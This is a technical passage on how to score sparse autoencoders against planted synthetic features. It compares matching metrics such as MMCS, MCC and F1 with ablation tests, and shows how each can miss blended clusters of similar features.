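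Chen and colleagues plot a similar curve for language models, where the true features are unknown. They train several SAEs from different random seeds, take one as the reference, and find the best match for each of its latents in every other SAE. For each τ, they plot the share of reference latents whose best match exceeds τ in all the other runs. This measures whether training gives the same result each time. SAEs that blended the same features in every run would look just as consistent as SAEs that separated them.

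For planted data, the same plot should also show the share of planted features whose highest cosine with another planted feature exceeds τ. The area under this second curve is the nearest-neighbour similarity. For uniform directions in 100 dimensions, the second curve drops to zero by about 0.5, so a recovery curve that is still high at 0.9 is evidence that the features themselves were learned. In the running example, the second curve stays at 100% up to 0.8, so below that threshold a feature could count as recovered only because a sibling was learned.

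The two curves together make the single-member dictionary easy to recognise. Its recovery curve falls from 100% to 10% at 0.8, where the similarity curve falls to zero, and stays at 10% up to 1. In the mixed data, the dictionary that merges each cluster has an MMCS of 0.991, which does not reveal the merging, but its recovery curve drops from 100% to 90% at 0.906 and then stays flat. The similarity curve stays at 10% until it falls to zero at 0.8, which shows that a tenth of the features are clustered, the same share that is lost when the recovery curve drops.

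An experimenter who needs one number for an abstract can still pick a threshold, preferably before seeing any results, and mark it with a vertical line on the plot. The preferred value is √((1 + ρ)/2), calculated for the closest features in the data. The mean-direction and noisy complete dictionaries remain indistinguishable in practice, because their curves are single steps at 0.906 and 0.90.

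## One-to-one matching and its ambiguity within clusters

The mean-direction dictionary scores well on MMCS and the recovery rate because both metrics allow one latent to be the best match for any number of planted features. The obvious remedy is to match features to latents one-to-one. The mean-direction dictionary can then match at most one feature in ten, and its recovery rate at a threshold of 0.90 falls from 100% to 10%.

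### Greedy pairing

The usual pairing algorithm in dictionary learning, as Chevallier and colleagues describe it, works as follows:

1. Compute the absolute cosine between every planted feature and every latent.
2. Pick the largest value in the table. If it exceeds the threshold, count that feature as recovered.
3. Set the feature's row and the latent's column to zero, so that neither can pair again.
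4. Repeat, once for each planted feature.

The result can depend on the order in which atoms are paired. Chevallier and colleagues show this with three atoms and a threshold of 0.99. A dash stands for any value below the threshold.

| | w_1 | w_2 | w_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_1 | 0.998 | 0.996 | – |
| v_2 | 0.997 | – | – |
| v_3 | – | – | 0.995 |

The greedy algorithm starts with the largest value and pairs v_1 with w_1. It then pairs v_3 with w_3, which leaves v_2 with only w_2, a match below the threshold, so the detection rate is 66%. For the same dictionary, pairing v_1 with w_2 and v_2 with w_1 instead gives 100%.

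This can only happen when planted features lie very close together. The latent w_1 is 3.6 degrees from v_1 and 4.4 degrees from v_2, so v_1 and v_2 are at most 8.1 degrees apart and have a cosine of at least 0.990. They are also at least 3 degrees apart, because w_2 is 5.1 degrees from v_1 but more than 8.1 degrees from v_2.

The order of pairing can change the count only if some latent passes the threshold for two features. If the threshold is strict enough to prevent this, free maxima, greedy pairing and the best possible pairing all give the same recovery rate. A threshold of 0.99 is easily strict enough for the 50 random atoms in Chevallier and colleagues' experiment, which explains why the paired and unpaired detection rates were almost identical.

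When features do compete for matches, the greedy count is at least half the best possible count, because each pair the greedy method picks can block at most two pairs of a better matching. The example reaches this worst case if v_3 and w_3 are removed, since greedy matching then gives 50% and the best matching gives 100%.

### Optimal assignment

The Hungarian algorithm avoids the dependence on order by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. It adds features one at a time and reassigns an earlier feature's latent to a new feature if that gives a higher total. In the example, it pairs v_2 with w_1 and moves v_1 to w_2, which lowers v_1's cosine by only 0.002.

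The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute cosine under this pairing:

MCC = (1/min(L, N)) · max over pairings M of Σ_(i,j)∈M |cos(v_i, w_j)|

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, take the measure from independent component analysis, a related method for separating mixed signals. The time needed to compute the measure grows with the cube of the number of directions. Comparing two dictionaries of 65,536 latents took them a few hours on a multi-core processor.

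The matching with the highest total cosine doesn't always recover the most features. Suppose v_1 has cosines of 1.00 and 0.94 with two latents, and v_2 has cosines of 0.94 and 0.90 with the same two. The Hungarian algorithm chooses 1.00 + 0.90 over 0.94 + 0.94, but at a threshold of 0.93 the first pairing recovers one feature and the second recovers both. An experimenter who wants a one-to-one recovery rate should therefore replace each cosine with 1 if it meets the threshold and 0 if it doesn't before running the algorithm.

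Matching can also allow for other symmetries. *RoseCDL* (Yehya, Benbakoura et al., 2026) learns short patterns that can start anywhere in a signal, so it aligns true and learned patterns using a convolutional version of cosine similarity.

### Distances between whole dictionaries

Another approach keeps the free maxima but takes them in both directions. In the signal-processing literature, the best cosine of each planted feature is its recall score, and the best cosine of each latent is its precision score. The angle-based distance in Chevallier and colleagues' experiment, which Skretting and Engan proposed in 2011, averages the angles for all L + N scores. This approach still doesn't penalize duplicates or shared matches.

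The transport distance of Chevallier and colleagues lies between free maxima and one-to-one pairing. Each planted feature holds a mass of 1/N, each latent has room for 1/L, and T_ij is the mass that moves from feature i to latent j. The distance is the cheapest way to move everything:

d_W = min over T of (Σ_ij T_ij D_ij^p)^(1/p), with D_ij = √(2(1 − |cos(v_i, w_j)|))

The paper also sets every entry of T to 1/(LN). If T were really fixed this way, there would be nothing to minimise and two identical dictionaries would have a positive distance, so the intended constraint is presumably only that all directions carry equal weight. If L = N, the plan with the smallest total distance is a one-to-one pairing. If there are ten features per latent, each latent can take the weight of exactly ten features, so a latent at a cluster's mean can be matched to the whole cluster.

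### Whether matching removes the inflation

The table lists these scores for the example dictionaries and for another dictionary that contains ten copies of each cluster's mean direction. The transport distance uses p = 1. Higher is better for the first two scores, and lower is better for the two distances.

| Dictionary | Features isolated, of ten | MCC | Matched total divided by N | Average angle | Transport distance |
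|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-member | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 30.2° | 0.57 |
| Mean-direction | 0 | 0.906 | 0.091 | 25.1° | 0.435 |
| Ten copies of each mean | 0 | 0.906 | 0.906 | 25.1° | 0.435 |
| Noisy complete | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.447 |

MCC improves on MMCS by scoring the single-member dictionary above the mean-direction one, so it passes the oracle test that MMCS fails. It also gives a score of 1.00 to a perfect dictionary of 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, while MMCS gives about 0.35.

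But MCC still scores the mean-direction dictionary above the noisy complete one, because it divides by min(L, N). With one latent per cluster, MCC averages over one pair per cluster and ignores the nine features in each cluster that have no partner. Dividing by N instead gives the mean-direction dictionary 0.091, which describes it much better, but this also limits the perfect dictionary of 4,096 latents to 0.25. An experimenter can report both versions, or give L/N next to the MCC.

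The divisor matters even more in the mixed data, where 900 features are isolated and 100 lie in ten clusters. The dictionary that merges each cluster has 910 latents and an MCC of 0.999, against 0.990 for the dictionary with a latent at cosine 0.99 to every feature. Dividing by N instead gives 0.909 and 0.990, which ranks them correctly. With the transport distance, the order depends on p. Each latent can take only 1.1 features, so most of the clustered features must be matched to latents perpendicular to them. The merging dictionary is slightly closer to the planted one with p = 1, at 0.131 against 0.141, but much farther away with p = 2, at 0.42 against 0.14.

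Changing the divisor doesn't help when the dictionary contains ten copies of the cluster mean. Each copy has a cosine of 0.906 with every sibling, so any pairing within the cluster scores 0.906, which is again higher than the noisy complete dictionary's score. An SAE gains nothing from exact copies, but they give the score for no separation within the cluster. As the copies move from the mean to different siblings, MCC rises from 0.906 to 1. The full range from no separation to perfect separation therefore covers less than a tenth of the scale, and ordinary noise in the latents can easily lower MCC by as much.

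### Counting distinct matches

The uniqueness score in *SynthSAEBench* is the number of distinct best matches divided by the number of latents. It detects copies of a single planted feature, since ten of them score 0.1, but it is less sensitive to copies of a cluster's mean direction, which have no clear best match. If a cluster has ten siblings and ten such copies, and small random errors decide which sibling is closest to each copy, each sibling is left out with probability 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, so the expected score is about 0.65. For larger clusters with as many copies as siblings, the expected score approaches 0.63.

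Uniqueness is even higher with fewer near-copies of the mean. Its expected value is 0.82 for five copies and 0.95 for two, and a single copy always scores 1.0, the same as the noisy complete dictionary.

Random latents also score high on uniqueness when the dictionary is narrow. At the benchmark's recommended size, the best matches of 4,096 random latents would be spread more or less at random over 16,384 features, so two latents would rarely share a match. The expected uniqueness is about 0.88.

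### Near-ties between siblings

An optimal pairing gives every latent a partner, even when another partner would do nearly as well. Suppose latents w_a and w_b have been paired with features v_i and v_j. Swapping the partners lowers the total, in signed cosines, by

(w_a − w_b) · (v_i − v_j)

Swapping the latents matched to two features lowers the summed cosine similarity only slightly if either the two latents or the two features are nearly the same. For two isolated features with exact latents, the sum falls by 2. For two siblings in the running example, it falls by only 0.40 even if the SAE has learned both exactly, and by 0.36 in the noisy complete dictionary. If both latents are exact copies of the cluster mean, the sum doesn't change. If each copy is off by one degree, the sum falls by at most 0.022, which changes the MCC of a thousand features by about 0.00002.

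The average is therefore stable even though the individual pairs are not. Retraining or using a slightly different sample could pair latent 12 with a different feature in the same cluster without visibly changing the MCC. The pairing alone is not enough evidence for a claim such as "latent 12 has learned feature 7".

An experimenter can test how much each matched pair matters by forbidding it, finding the best matching without it, and recording the drop in total similarity. The drop is 0.36 for every feature in the noisy complete dictionary and zero for copies of the mean, although their MCCs differ by only 0.006. Dividing by 2(1 − ρ), the drop for siblings that are recovered exactly, gives 0.9 and 0. The calculation takes little compute because each forbidden pair requires only one more chain of swaps, rather than solving the matching again from scratch.

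The drop needs careful interpretation. If the dictionary has fewer latents than features, the matching can pair a latent with an unpaired sibling feature instead, so the drop is 0.20 for the single-member dictionary and zero for the mean-direction one. A spare copy of a correct latent also reduces the drop to zero, since the matching can pair the feature with the copy. The experimenter can recognise this case because the replacement latent was previously unpaired and has a cosine near 1 with the feature.

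### Matching latents between training runs

For real language models, researchers often match the latents of two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents. Both were trained on activations from one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions (the learned directions) and once on the encoder directions, which determine what each latent responds to. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

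By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. On the larger model Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30% of them.

Paulo and Belrose also compared the optimal pairing with free maxima, which earlier work had used for the same purpose. Most latents had the same cosine either way, and the fraction of shared latents hardly changed. This doesn't show that the choice rarely matters, because their two dictionaries had the same size and every latent could have its own partner. When 16,384 planted features are matched to 4,096 latents, free maxima have to reuse latents. Agreement between the two methods also doesn't rule out blends, since ten copies of a mean direction score 0.906 under both.

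A cutoff of 0.7 on the decoder alone would count two different siblings as the same latent, because their cosine is 0.8. The encoder condition can prevent this, unless the encoder merely copies the decoder. To read one sibling's strength without interference from the other nine, a linear encoder has to cancel their shared part. In the running example, the ten encoder directions that do this have a pairwise cosine of −0.11, so if two SAEs had each separated the siblings this way, different siblings would not be counted as the same latent.

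### Agreement between runs as a proxy for recovery

Song and colleagues use agreement between runs as evidence of recovery. They compute the MCC between two learned dictionaries of the same size and average it over pairs of runs. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, calls this between-run MCC a justifiable proxy for alignment with the true features and a practical lower bound on it.

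They offer a theoretical reason based on the spark condition, which a dictionary satisfies if no two different combinations of k active latents produce the same activation. If two SAEs meet this condition, always use at most k latents and perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of inputs, their dictionaries must be the same apart from order, sign and scale. The number of inputs the theorem requires is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents. For 16 latents with three active, that is 940,800, while the matching experiment used 50,000. The experiment could still succeed, because this many inputs is sufficient but not necessary. The 2026 version describes high agreement on real models as evidence of approximate consistency, not a formal guarantee.

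In that experiment, Song and colleagues planted 16 random features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and trained SAEs with 16 latents from five random starts. TopK reached an MCC of 0.97 with the planted features. A standard ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty peaked at 0.72 and ended at 0.63. For both designs, the MCC between runs followed the same course during training as the MCC with the planted features and ended at a similar value.

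However, eight dimensions is a very small space. By a rough calculation, 16 random latents would have an MCC of about 0.6 with the planted features, so the standard SAE did little better than chance. The test shows that agreement and recovery are both high when training succeeds and both near chance when it fails, but it provides little evidence about cases where training partly succeeds.

Their larger designs vary the dictionary size. With 80 planted features and 160 latents, the MCC with the planted features was 0.95, but the between-run MCC was 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call selection ambiguity, in which the SAEs learn several good latents for the same feature and different runs learn different ones. The divisor probably contributes too, because the first score averages over the best 80 latents and the second over all 160.

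With 800 planted features and 80 latents, the two scores were 0.75 and 0.60. The appendix repeats this design in 20 dimensions and divides the planted features into equal groups, so that all features active on an input come from one group. The feature directions within a group are random, so these groups are not clusters in the sense used here.

| Groups | MCC with planted features | Between-run MCC |
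|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.742 | 0.621 |
| 10 | 0.747 | 0.634 |
| 50 | 0.740 | 0.651 |
| 100 | 0.746 | 0.665 |
| Random latents (rough calculation) | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The random latents come surprisingly close. They score higher against the planted features than against each other only because each latent can be matched to any of 800 planted features but only 80 latents in another run. Between-run agreement can therefore be the lower of the two scores even when neither dictionary has learned anything, which weakens the case for treating agreement as a lower bound.

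In the row with 100 groups, each group has eight features, and each input combines eight features from one group, apparently all of them. If the feature strengths are independent Gaussian numbers, as in the first experiment, many other sets of eight directions would generate exactly the same data, so no method could tell which set the experimenters had planted. Yet the MCC with the planted features is as high as in the other rows, and agreement between runs is higher than in any other row. Song and colleagues conclude that grouping makes learning more consistent without affecting recovery. A more cautious reading is that an MCC of 0.75 in this design doesn't require recovering individual features, and that runs can agree more without recovering more of them.

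On Pythia-160M, they trained seven SAE designs with 16,384 latents and found a between-run MCC of about 0.80 for TopK. Rare latents agreed less across runs than common ones, with an average cosine of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. They also had a language model describe matched latents from two runs and rate how similar the descriptions were. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, and pairs with cosines near 0.1 averaged about 2. The top group covers cosines from 0.58 to 1.00, so it would include a match between two siblings at 0.8 as well as exact matches.

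Paulo and Belrose had found the opposite ranking on GPT-2, where their ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs. The two papers differ in model, dictionary size and score, and Song and colleagues chose each design's settings to maximise agreement. So it isn't clear whether TopK is more consistent in general or only after such tuning.

### Whether two runs can agree on the same blend

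Agreement between two runs is misleading if both make the same mistake. The table compares pairs of hypothetical runs. In the last row, each run has learned a random quarter of 16,384 unclustered features in 768 dimensions.

| What each run has learned | MCC with planted features | Between-run MCC |
|---|---|---|
| The mean of each cluster | 0.906 | 1.00 |
| One exact member of each cluster, chosen at random | 1.00 | 0.82 |
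| A noisy latent for every feature, with independent errors | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| A random quarter of unclustered features, exactly | 1.00 | about 0.35 |

The runs that blend every cluster agree perfectly, while those that isolate all ten siblings have an agreement of only 0.81. The errors in the isolating runs are independent, so the cosine between their latents is 0.90 × 0.90. The first row is also a counterexample to the lower bound, since its runs agree with each other better than with the planted features.

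Shared blends are likely because reconstruction favours the mean direction when each cluster has one latent and one sibling fires at a time. If the siblings are equally frequent and equally strong, this direction is the unique minimum of the reconstruction loss, so any two runs that reach it will learn the same blend.

The theorem doesn't exclude such blends in practice, because it requires near-perfect reconstruction. The mean direction leaves 18% of an input's squared length unexplained, and SAEs trained on language models leave about as much. For example, the Gemma SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained leaves 15% of the variance unexplained.

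Song and colleagues found some evidence that errors differ between runs. When they gave TopK too few or too many active latents, agreement between runs fell along with recovery. But their planted directions were random, and without clusters there is no mean direction close to many features at once for the runs to share.

Low agreement is easier to interpret if the dictionary has room for every feature. If every latent in both runs has a cosine of at least c with its own feature, the between-run MCC is at least 2c² − 1. An MCC of 0.80 therefore means that at least one run has learned some feature with a cosine below 0.95. This inference fails in a narrower dictionary, because two runs can learn different sets of features perfectly, as in the last row of the table. Paulo and Belrose found that many latents without a counterpart in other runs were still easy to interpret, which is consistent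 with this explanation.

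## Tests that tell features in the same cluster apart

In the running example, 80% of each planted feature's squared length lies along the direction it shares with its siblings, so a score that tells siblings apart has to respond to the other 20%. Some candidate scores need only the cosines the experimenter already has, while others use the inputs on which each latent fires. Unless a source is named, the values below are calculated for the example dictionaries.

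### The margin

The margin of a latent is its cosine with the best-matching planted feature minus its cosine with the second best:

margin(w) = cos(w, v_best) − cos(w, v_second)

A mean direction has the same cosine with all ten siblings, so its margin is 0. An exact copy of one sibling has a margin of 1 − 0.8 = 0.20. A latent in the noisy complete dictionary has a margin of 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18 if its error lies outside the cluster's span. If the error points in a random direction, some of it falls along the siblings, and the margin is typically about 0.17 in 768 dimensions and 0.15 in 100 dimensions.

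An exact latent has a margin of 1 − b_i, where b_i is its feature's highest cosine with another planted feature. This margin is smaller when the feature has closer neighbors, so margins from different clusters aren't comparable until each is divided by 1 − b_i. After the division, an exact latent scores 1 in any cluster, and the noisy latent scores 0.90.

The margin is calculated for each latent, so averaging it over latents ignores missed features. The experimenter can instead count a planted feature as separated if it is the best match of some latent whose divided margin is at least 0.5. The cut-off is arbitrary, but it gives the correct share of separated features for all three dictionaries: 10% for the single-member dictionary, 0% for the mean-direction dictionary and 100% for the noisy complete one.

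A large margin doesn't guarantee a good match. A latent along the private part u_1 has a cosine of only 0.447 with v_1, but its cosine with every sibling is 0, so its margin is also 0.447, more than twice that of an exact copy. The poor match isn't always a fault, because a dictionary with one latent along μ and ten along the private parts can rebuild every sibling exactly from two latents. Its MMCS is 0.894, below the 0.906 of the mean-direction dictionary, and only the margin shows that it distinguishes all ten siblings. The margin is therefore best reported next to the cosine.

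### The cosine without the shared part

Another option is to remove the cluster's mean direction m from both vectors before comparing them:

projected cosine = cos(w − (w·m)m, v_i − (v_i·m)m)

For the noisy complete dictionary, the projection lowers the cosine from 0.90 to about 0.66, because it removes most of the feature but leaves the error at full length. To reach a projected cosine of 0.90, the latent would need an ordinary cosine of about 0.98. The projection reduces a mean direction to zero, so its projected cosine is undefined and is best counted as 0.

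| Dictionary | MMCS | Margin, average over latents | Projected cosine, average over features | Features separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-member | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Mean-direction | 0.906 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Noisy complete | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 100% |

Projecting out the mean direction also makes the random baseline useful again. Two features in the same cluster then have a cosine of −0.11, so a latent that matches one of them doesn't raise the others' scores. Missed features therefore score about the same as they would against random latents.

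The projected cosine can be misleading because it rescales whatever remains after projection to full length. Suppose a latent is one degree from the mean, tilted towards feature 7. Its projected cosine with feature 7 is a perfect 1, although its margin is only 0.008. Experimenters should therefore also report the length of the remainder, which is 0.02 for this latent and 0.42 for an exact sibling. The projected cosine also requires known clusters, whereas the margin works for any arrangement, including chains of overlapping directions.

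### A formal test for merged features

Plascencia counts a latent as merging two planted features if it lies within 0.05 of a combination of them in which both have a weight of at least 0.1, and its cosine with each is at most 0.90. By this definition, there were no merges in the 200 runs mentioned earlier or in a further 3,300 runs with ordinary minibatch training, which covered all 165 planned settings.

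The planted directions in those runs were random. If they were clustered, this test would miss the blends it is meant to find. An even blend of two siblings whose cosine is 0.8 has a cosine of 0.949 with each, so the blend fails the test's last condition. The test can detect an even blend only when the two features have a cosine of 0.62 or less. It also covers only pairs, so it can't detect a latent that mixes ten features.

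A more general test would write each latent as a weighted sum of the planted features in its cluster plus a remainder. The mean direction has ten equal weights of 0.11, while a noisy complete latent has a weight of 0.90 on its own feature and 0 on the others. These weights are easy to compute if the cluster's features are linearly independent, but noise makes them less reliable as ρ approaches 1.

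### Scoring the cluster and its members separately

A two-level report records first whether the dictionary found the cluster's shared direction or subspace, and then whether it separated the members. A dictionary that found the cluster but not its members still gets credit for what it learned.

Principal angles measure how close two subspaces are. Chevallier, Barthélemy and Atif (2013), in *Metrics for Multivariate Dictionaries*, define them one at a time. The first is the smallest angle between any unit vector in one subspace and any in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. In practice, if the columns of A and B are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the angles. The chordal distance combines the angles into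 one number:

d_c = √(sin²θ_1 + sin²θ_2 + …)

The number of principal angles between two subspaces equals the dimension of the smaller one. The single-member and mean-direction dictionaries have one latent per cluster, and it lies in the cluster's span, so each has one principal angle of 0° and a distance of zero despite missing the cluster's other directions. Counting each missing direction as an angle of 90° corrects this.

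| Dictionary | Mean direction to latents' span | Chordal distance, out of 3.16 | Members separated, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-member | 25° | 3.0 | 1 |
| Mean-direction | 0° | 3.0 | 0 |
| Noisy complete | 10° | 2.2 | 10 |

If the errors of the noisy complete dictionary's ten latents are perpendicular to one another, one of the dictionary's angles is about 10° and the other nine are about 47°. Together, the latents locate the shared direction well because their errors partly average out, but they locate the directions in which siblings differ much less accurately.

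Comparing subspaces can't replace comparing individual features, because any ten independent directions in the cluster's span give a chordal distance of 0, even if none of them resembles a feature in the cluster. The experimenter also has to decide which latents belong to the cluster before computing the angles, for instance by assigning each latent to the cluster that contains its best match. Otherwise, a large dictionary would span the whole space and match every cluster perfectly.

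Dalili and Mahdavi already score synthetic data at the level of subspaces. They planted 256 features in a 768-dimensional space. Each feature was a subspace of one to sixteen dimensions, and each input combined four features. For each feature, they counted how many latents accounted for 90% of an SAE's output in its subspace and measured how much of the variance there the SAE explained. If the features in a cluster fire one at a time, a latent along their mean direction would score well on both measures, because it alone captures 82% of the squared length.

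### Precision, recall and F1

All the scores so far depend on the learned directions alone. Synthetic data also record which planted features were active on each input, so the experimenter can treat a latent as a detector of its matched feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature was active. Recall is the share of the feature's activations on which the latent fired. F1 combines them:

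F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A cluster's mean direction responds equally to every feature in the cluster of the same strength, so it fires for all of them. Its recall for any one feature is perfect, but its precision depends on how often the others fire without that feature.

| How the ten siblings fire | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, equally often | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
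| Independently, each on 1% of inputs | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Independently, each on 40% of inputs | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Always together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F1 clearly shows the blend in the first two rows. The 0.57 in the third row is less impressive than it looks, because a latent that fires on every input would score the same. In the last row, F1 can't detect the blend.

F1 can also be low when the learned direction is perfect. If the encoder copies the exact direction v_1, its response is 1 to its own feature and 0.8 to an equally strong sibling. A threshold between the two works when strengths are constant, but a sibling that is more than 25% stronger also passes the threshold. An encoder can avoid this by cancelling its response to the nine siblings, but its output then carries about 2.1 times as much noise as for an isolated feature, if the noise is equal in all dimensions.

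*SynthSAEBench* matches each latent to the planted feature with the highest absolute cosine and averages F1 over latents. A single-member dictionary with good encoders would score 1.00 even though it misses nine in ten features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) matches latents to planted features one-to-one, using only positive cosines, and averages F1 over the features. If unmatched features count as zero, the single-member dictionary would score 0.10, and the mean-direction dictionary would score about 0.02 when only one feature in a cluster fires at a time. That paper also reports F1 for the rarest quarter of the features, since an overall average could hide low scores on them.

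### What SynthSAEBench found

The benchmark's directions are not clustered, so its results show how direction scores and firing scores can differ even without close siblings. The results cover five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each, trained on 200 million samples with between 15 and 45 active latents allowed per input and five random seeds per setting.

Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC (the average cosine after one-to-one matching) and F1, but explained relatively little variance. MP-SAEs, which pick latents one at a time, explained the most variance but did poorly on MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored similarly on all three measures, and their F1 scores were nearly identical at 20 and 25 active latents. Allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision in every design.

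Among the SAEs, a Matryoshka SAE had the best F1, about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples, had a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contain the information needed for much better detection. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they learned from the true labels and each had its threshold tuned to maximise F1, while an SAE latent counts as firing whenever its value is above zero. Some of the gap may therefore come from the thresholds rather than the directions.

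Chanin reports that MCC and F1 don't always peak at the same number of active latents. MCC tends to stay high as more latents fire, while F1 falls beyond an optimum for most SAE designs. MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across 35 SAEs trained on the benchmark, yet in almost all of these SAEs, a classifier that could combine 16 latents detected single features with more than 99% accuracy. A group of latents can therefore identify a feature that no single latent represents cleanly.

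MCC rose and F1 fell for every SAE when the standard deviation of the benchmark's firing strengths was raised from 0.5 to 10, with mean strengths of 4 to 5. The standard L1 design had the best MCC at the high end of that range. The benchmark paper's explanation is that strong firings make a direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to tell from interference by other features.

Part of the fall in F1 may also come from the scoring rather than the SAEs. The generator sets negative strengths to zero, which affects about a third of all firings with a standard deviation of 10. The benchmark's definition still counts the feature as firing on those inputs, although it adds nothing to the activation. If the evaluation follows that definition, recall cannot exceed about 0.67 without false alarms, and F1 cannot exceed about 0.80.

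Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance in most designs and slightly lowered F1, but had no consistent effect on MCC. This is consistent with SAEs mixing features that fire together, and suggests that F1 may respond to this mixing more reliably than MCC.

### Removing the matched latent

A more direct check is to switch a latent off and see what changes. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, did this in a small network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of those features well. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on the compressed activations, each with 128 latents: a good one with four active latents per input and a deliberately poor one with 13. Bal then matched each feature to the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity.

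In the ablation test, Bal presented one feature alone, set its matched latent to zero and measured how much the network's output for that feature fell. Specificity is this drop divided by the average change in all other outputs. The median specificity was 169 for the good SAE and exactly zero for the poor one. The matched latent never fired in 500 presentations of its feature in 17 of the poor SAE's 22 pairs and in two of the good SAE's pairs. In the steering test, Bal forced the latent on when the feature was absent.

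*I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a forum post by the same author, claims in its subtitle that 77% of "recovered" features were causally inert. That is 17 of 22 features, but most of the 17 did not meet the usual standard for recovery, a cosine threshold of 0.90. At that threshold, SAEs with 13 active latents recovered only 11% of the features on average, or two or three of the 22. Bal names only one of the 17 as above the threshold, with a cosine of 0.92. Shi and colleagues repeat the 77% figure in their survey as if all 22 pairs had met the threshold.

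A rerun with fully reproducible training gave much lower rates among features above 0.90:

| SAE | Recovered, of 22 | Recovered but never fires |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 4 active latents | 22 | 2 (9%) |
| Poor, 13 active latents | 18 | 3 (17%) |

The poor SAE now recovered 18 features, up from two or three. Bal says the new procedure led to different weights, but such a large change still needs an explanation.

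The two cases in the good SAE had cosines above 0.999. In each, the feature pointed almost exactly opposite to another feature, and absolute cosines counted the same latent as a match for both, though it can fire for only one. Bal reports five such opposite pairs, the same as the number of inert matches in the rerun. A signed cosine would have rejected these matches without any ablation. The feature with a cosine of 0.92 is a better example of one whose matching latent points the right way but never fires.

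Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 on 83 concepts. Seven had a match above the threshold. One of those matches was inert, but seven is too few to estimate a rate. A few latents were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. Bal takes this as a sign that the dictionary splits concepts too little, but it would also happen if the estimated concept directions all shared a large common component, as features in the same cluster do.

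This is unreviewed work by an independent researcher on a toy model. It gives a reason to check whether a matched latent fires, which takes very little effort, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to other SAEs.

Ablation would not automatically reveal a blended cluster, either. In the running example, with 1,000 planted features in 100 clusters, each feature's output can be measured by projecting the reconstruction onto its direction. Removing a latent that points along a cluster's mean direction lowers the outputs of all ten features in that cluster equally and leaves the other 990 unchanged. The average change over all features other than the target is therefore tiny, and the specificity (the target's change divided by that average) is 111. For a latent that matches one feature exactly, it is 139. If the target is compared only with its siblings, these values fall to 1 and 1.25. A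 readout that cancels the overlap between siblings separates the two cases much better, because removing the exact latent then affects only its own feature, while removing the blended latent still affects all ten equally.

### When a blend may be good enough

These tests are arguably too strict. If ten features in the same cluster always fire together, or mean nearly the same thing, one latent may be adequate for all of them. Whether it is depends partly on what can be learned from the data about each feature.

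| How siblings fire (no noise) | What the data can determine |
|---|---|
| One at a time | Every sibling's direction |
| Always together, in fixed proportions | Only the direction of their weighted sum |
| Always together, with independent Gaussian strengths | The subspace and the spread within it, but not the members |
| Always together, with independent strengths spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Every sibling's direction, from the shape of the data |

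The objection is correct in the second row. The ten planted siblings act as one feature, so no method could recover them separately from the activations. The mean direction should therefore receive a full score when the proportions are equal.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, claims more broadly that if two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The last row is consistent with this because it assumes that the features' strengths are independent and evenly spread. Such strengths fill a box whose edges run along the features, but minimising reconstruction error alone does not favour those directions. One commenter on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* raised the same problem for its pairs of colours and shapes.

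Features in the same cluster can still be identifiable even though their directions are close. Chen and colleagues' identifiability result assumes that features are well separated either in their directions or in when they occur. Siblings that fire one at a time meet the second condition, since every input points exactly along one of them. If the ten siblings are equally frequent, blending them discards log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of recoverable information each time one fires.

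Identifying the active features in a cluster is harder when several fire at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) cites a classical guarantee that two standard sparse-coding methods will find the right set of n active directions if every pair of directions in the dictionary has an absolute cosine below 1/(2n − 1). For two active features, the limit is 0.33. At a cosine of 0.8, the guarantee covers only inputs with one active feature. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may still succeed when it isn't met.

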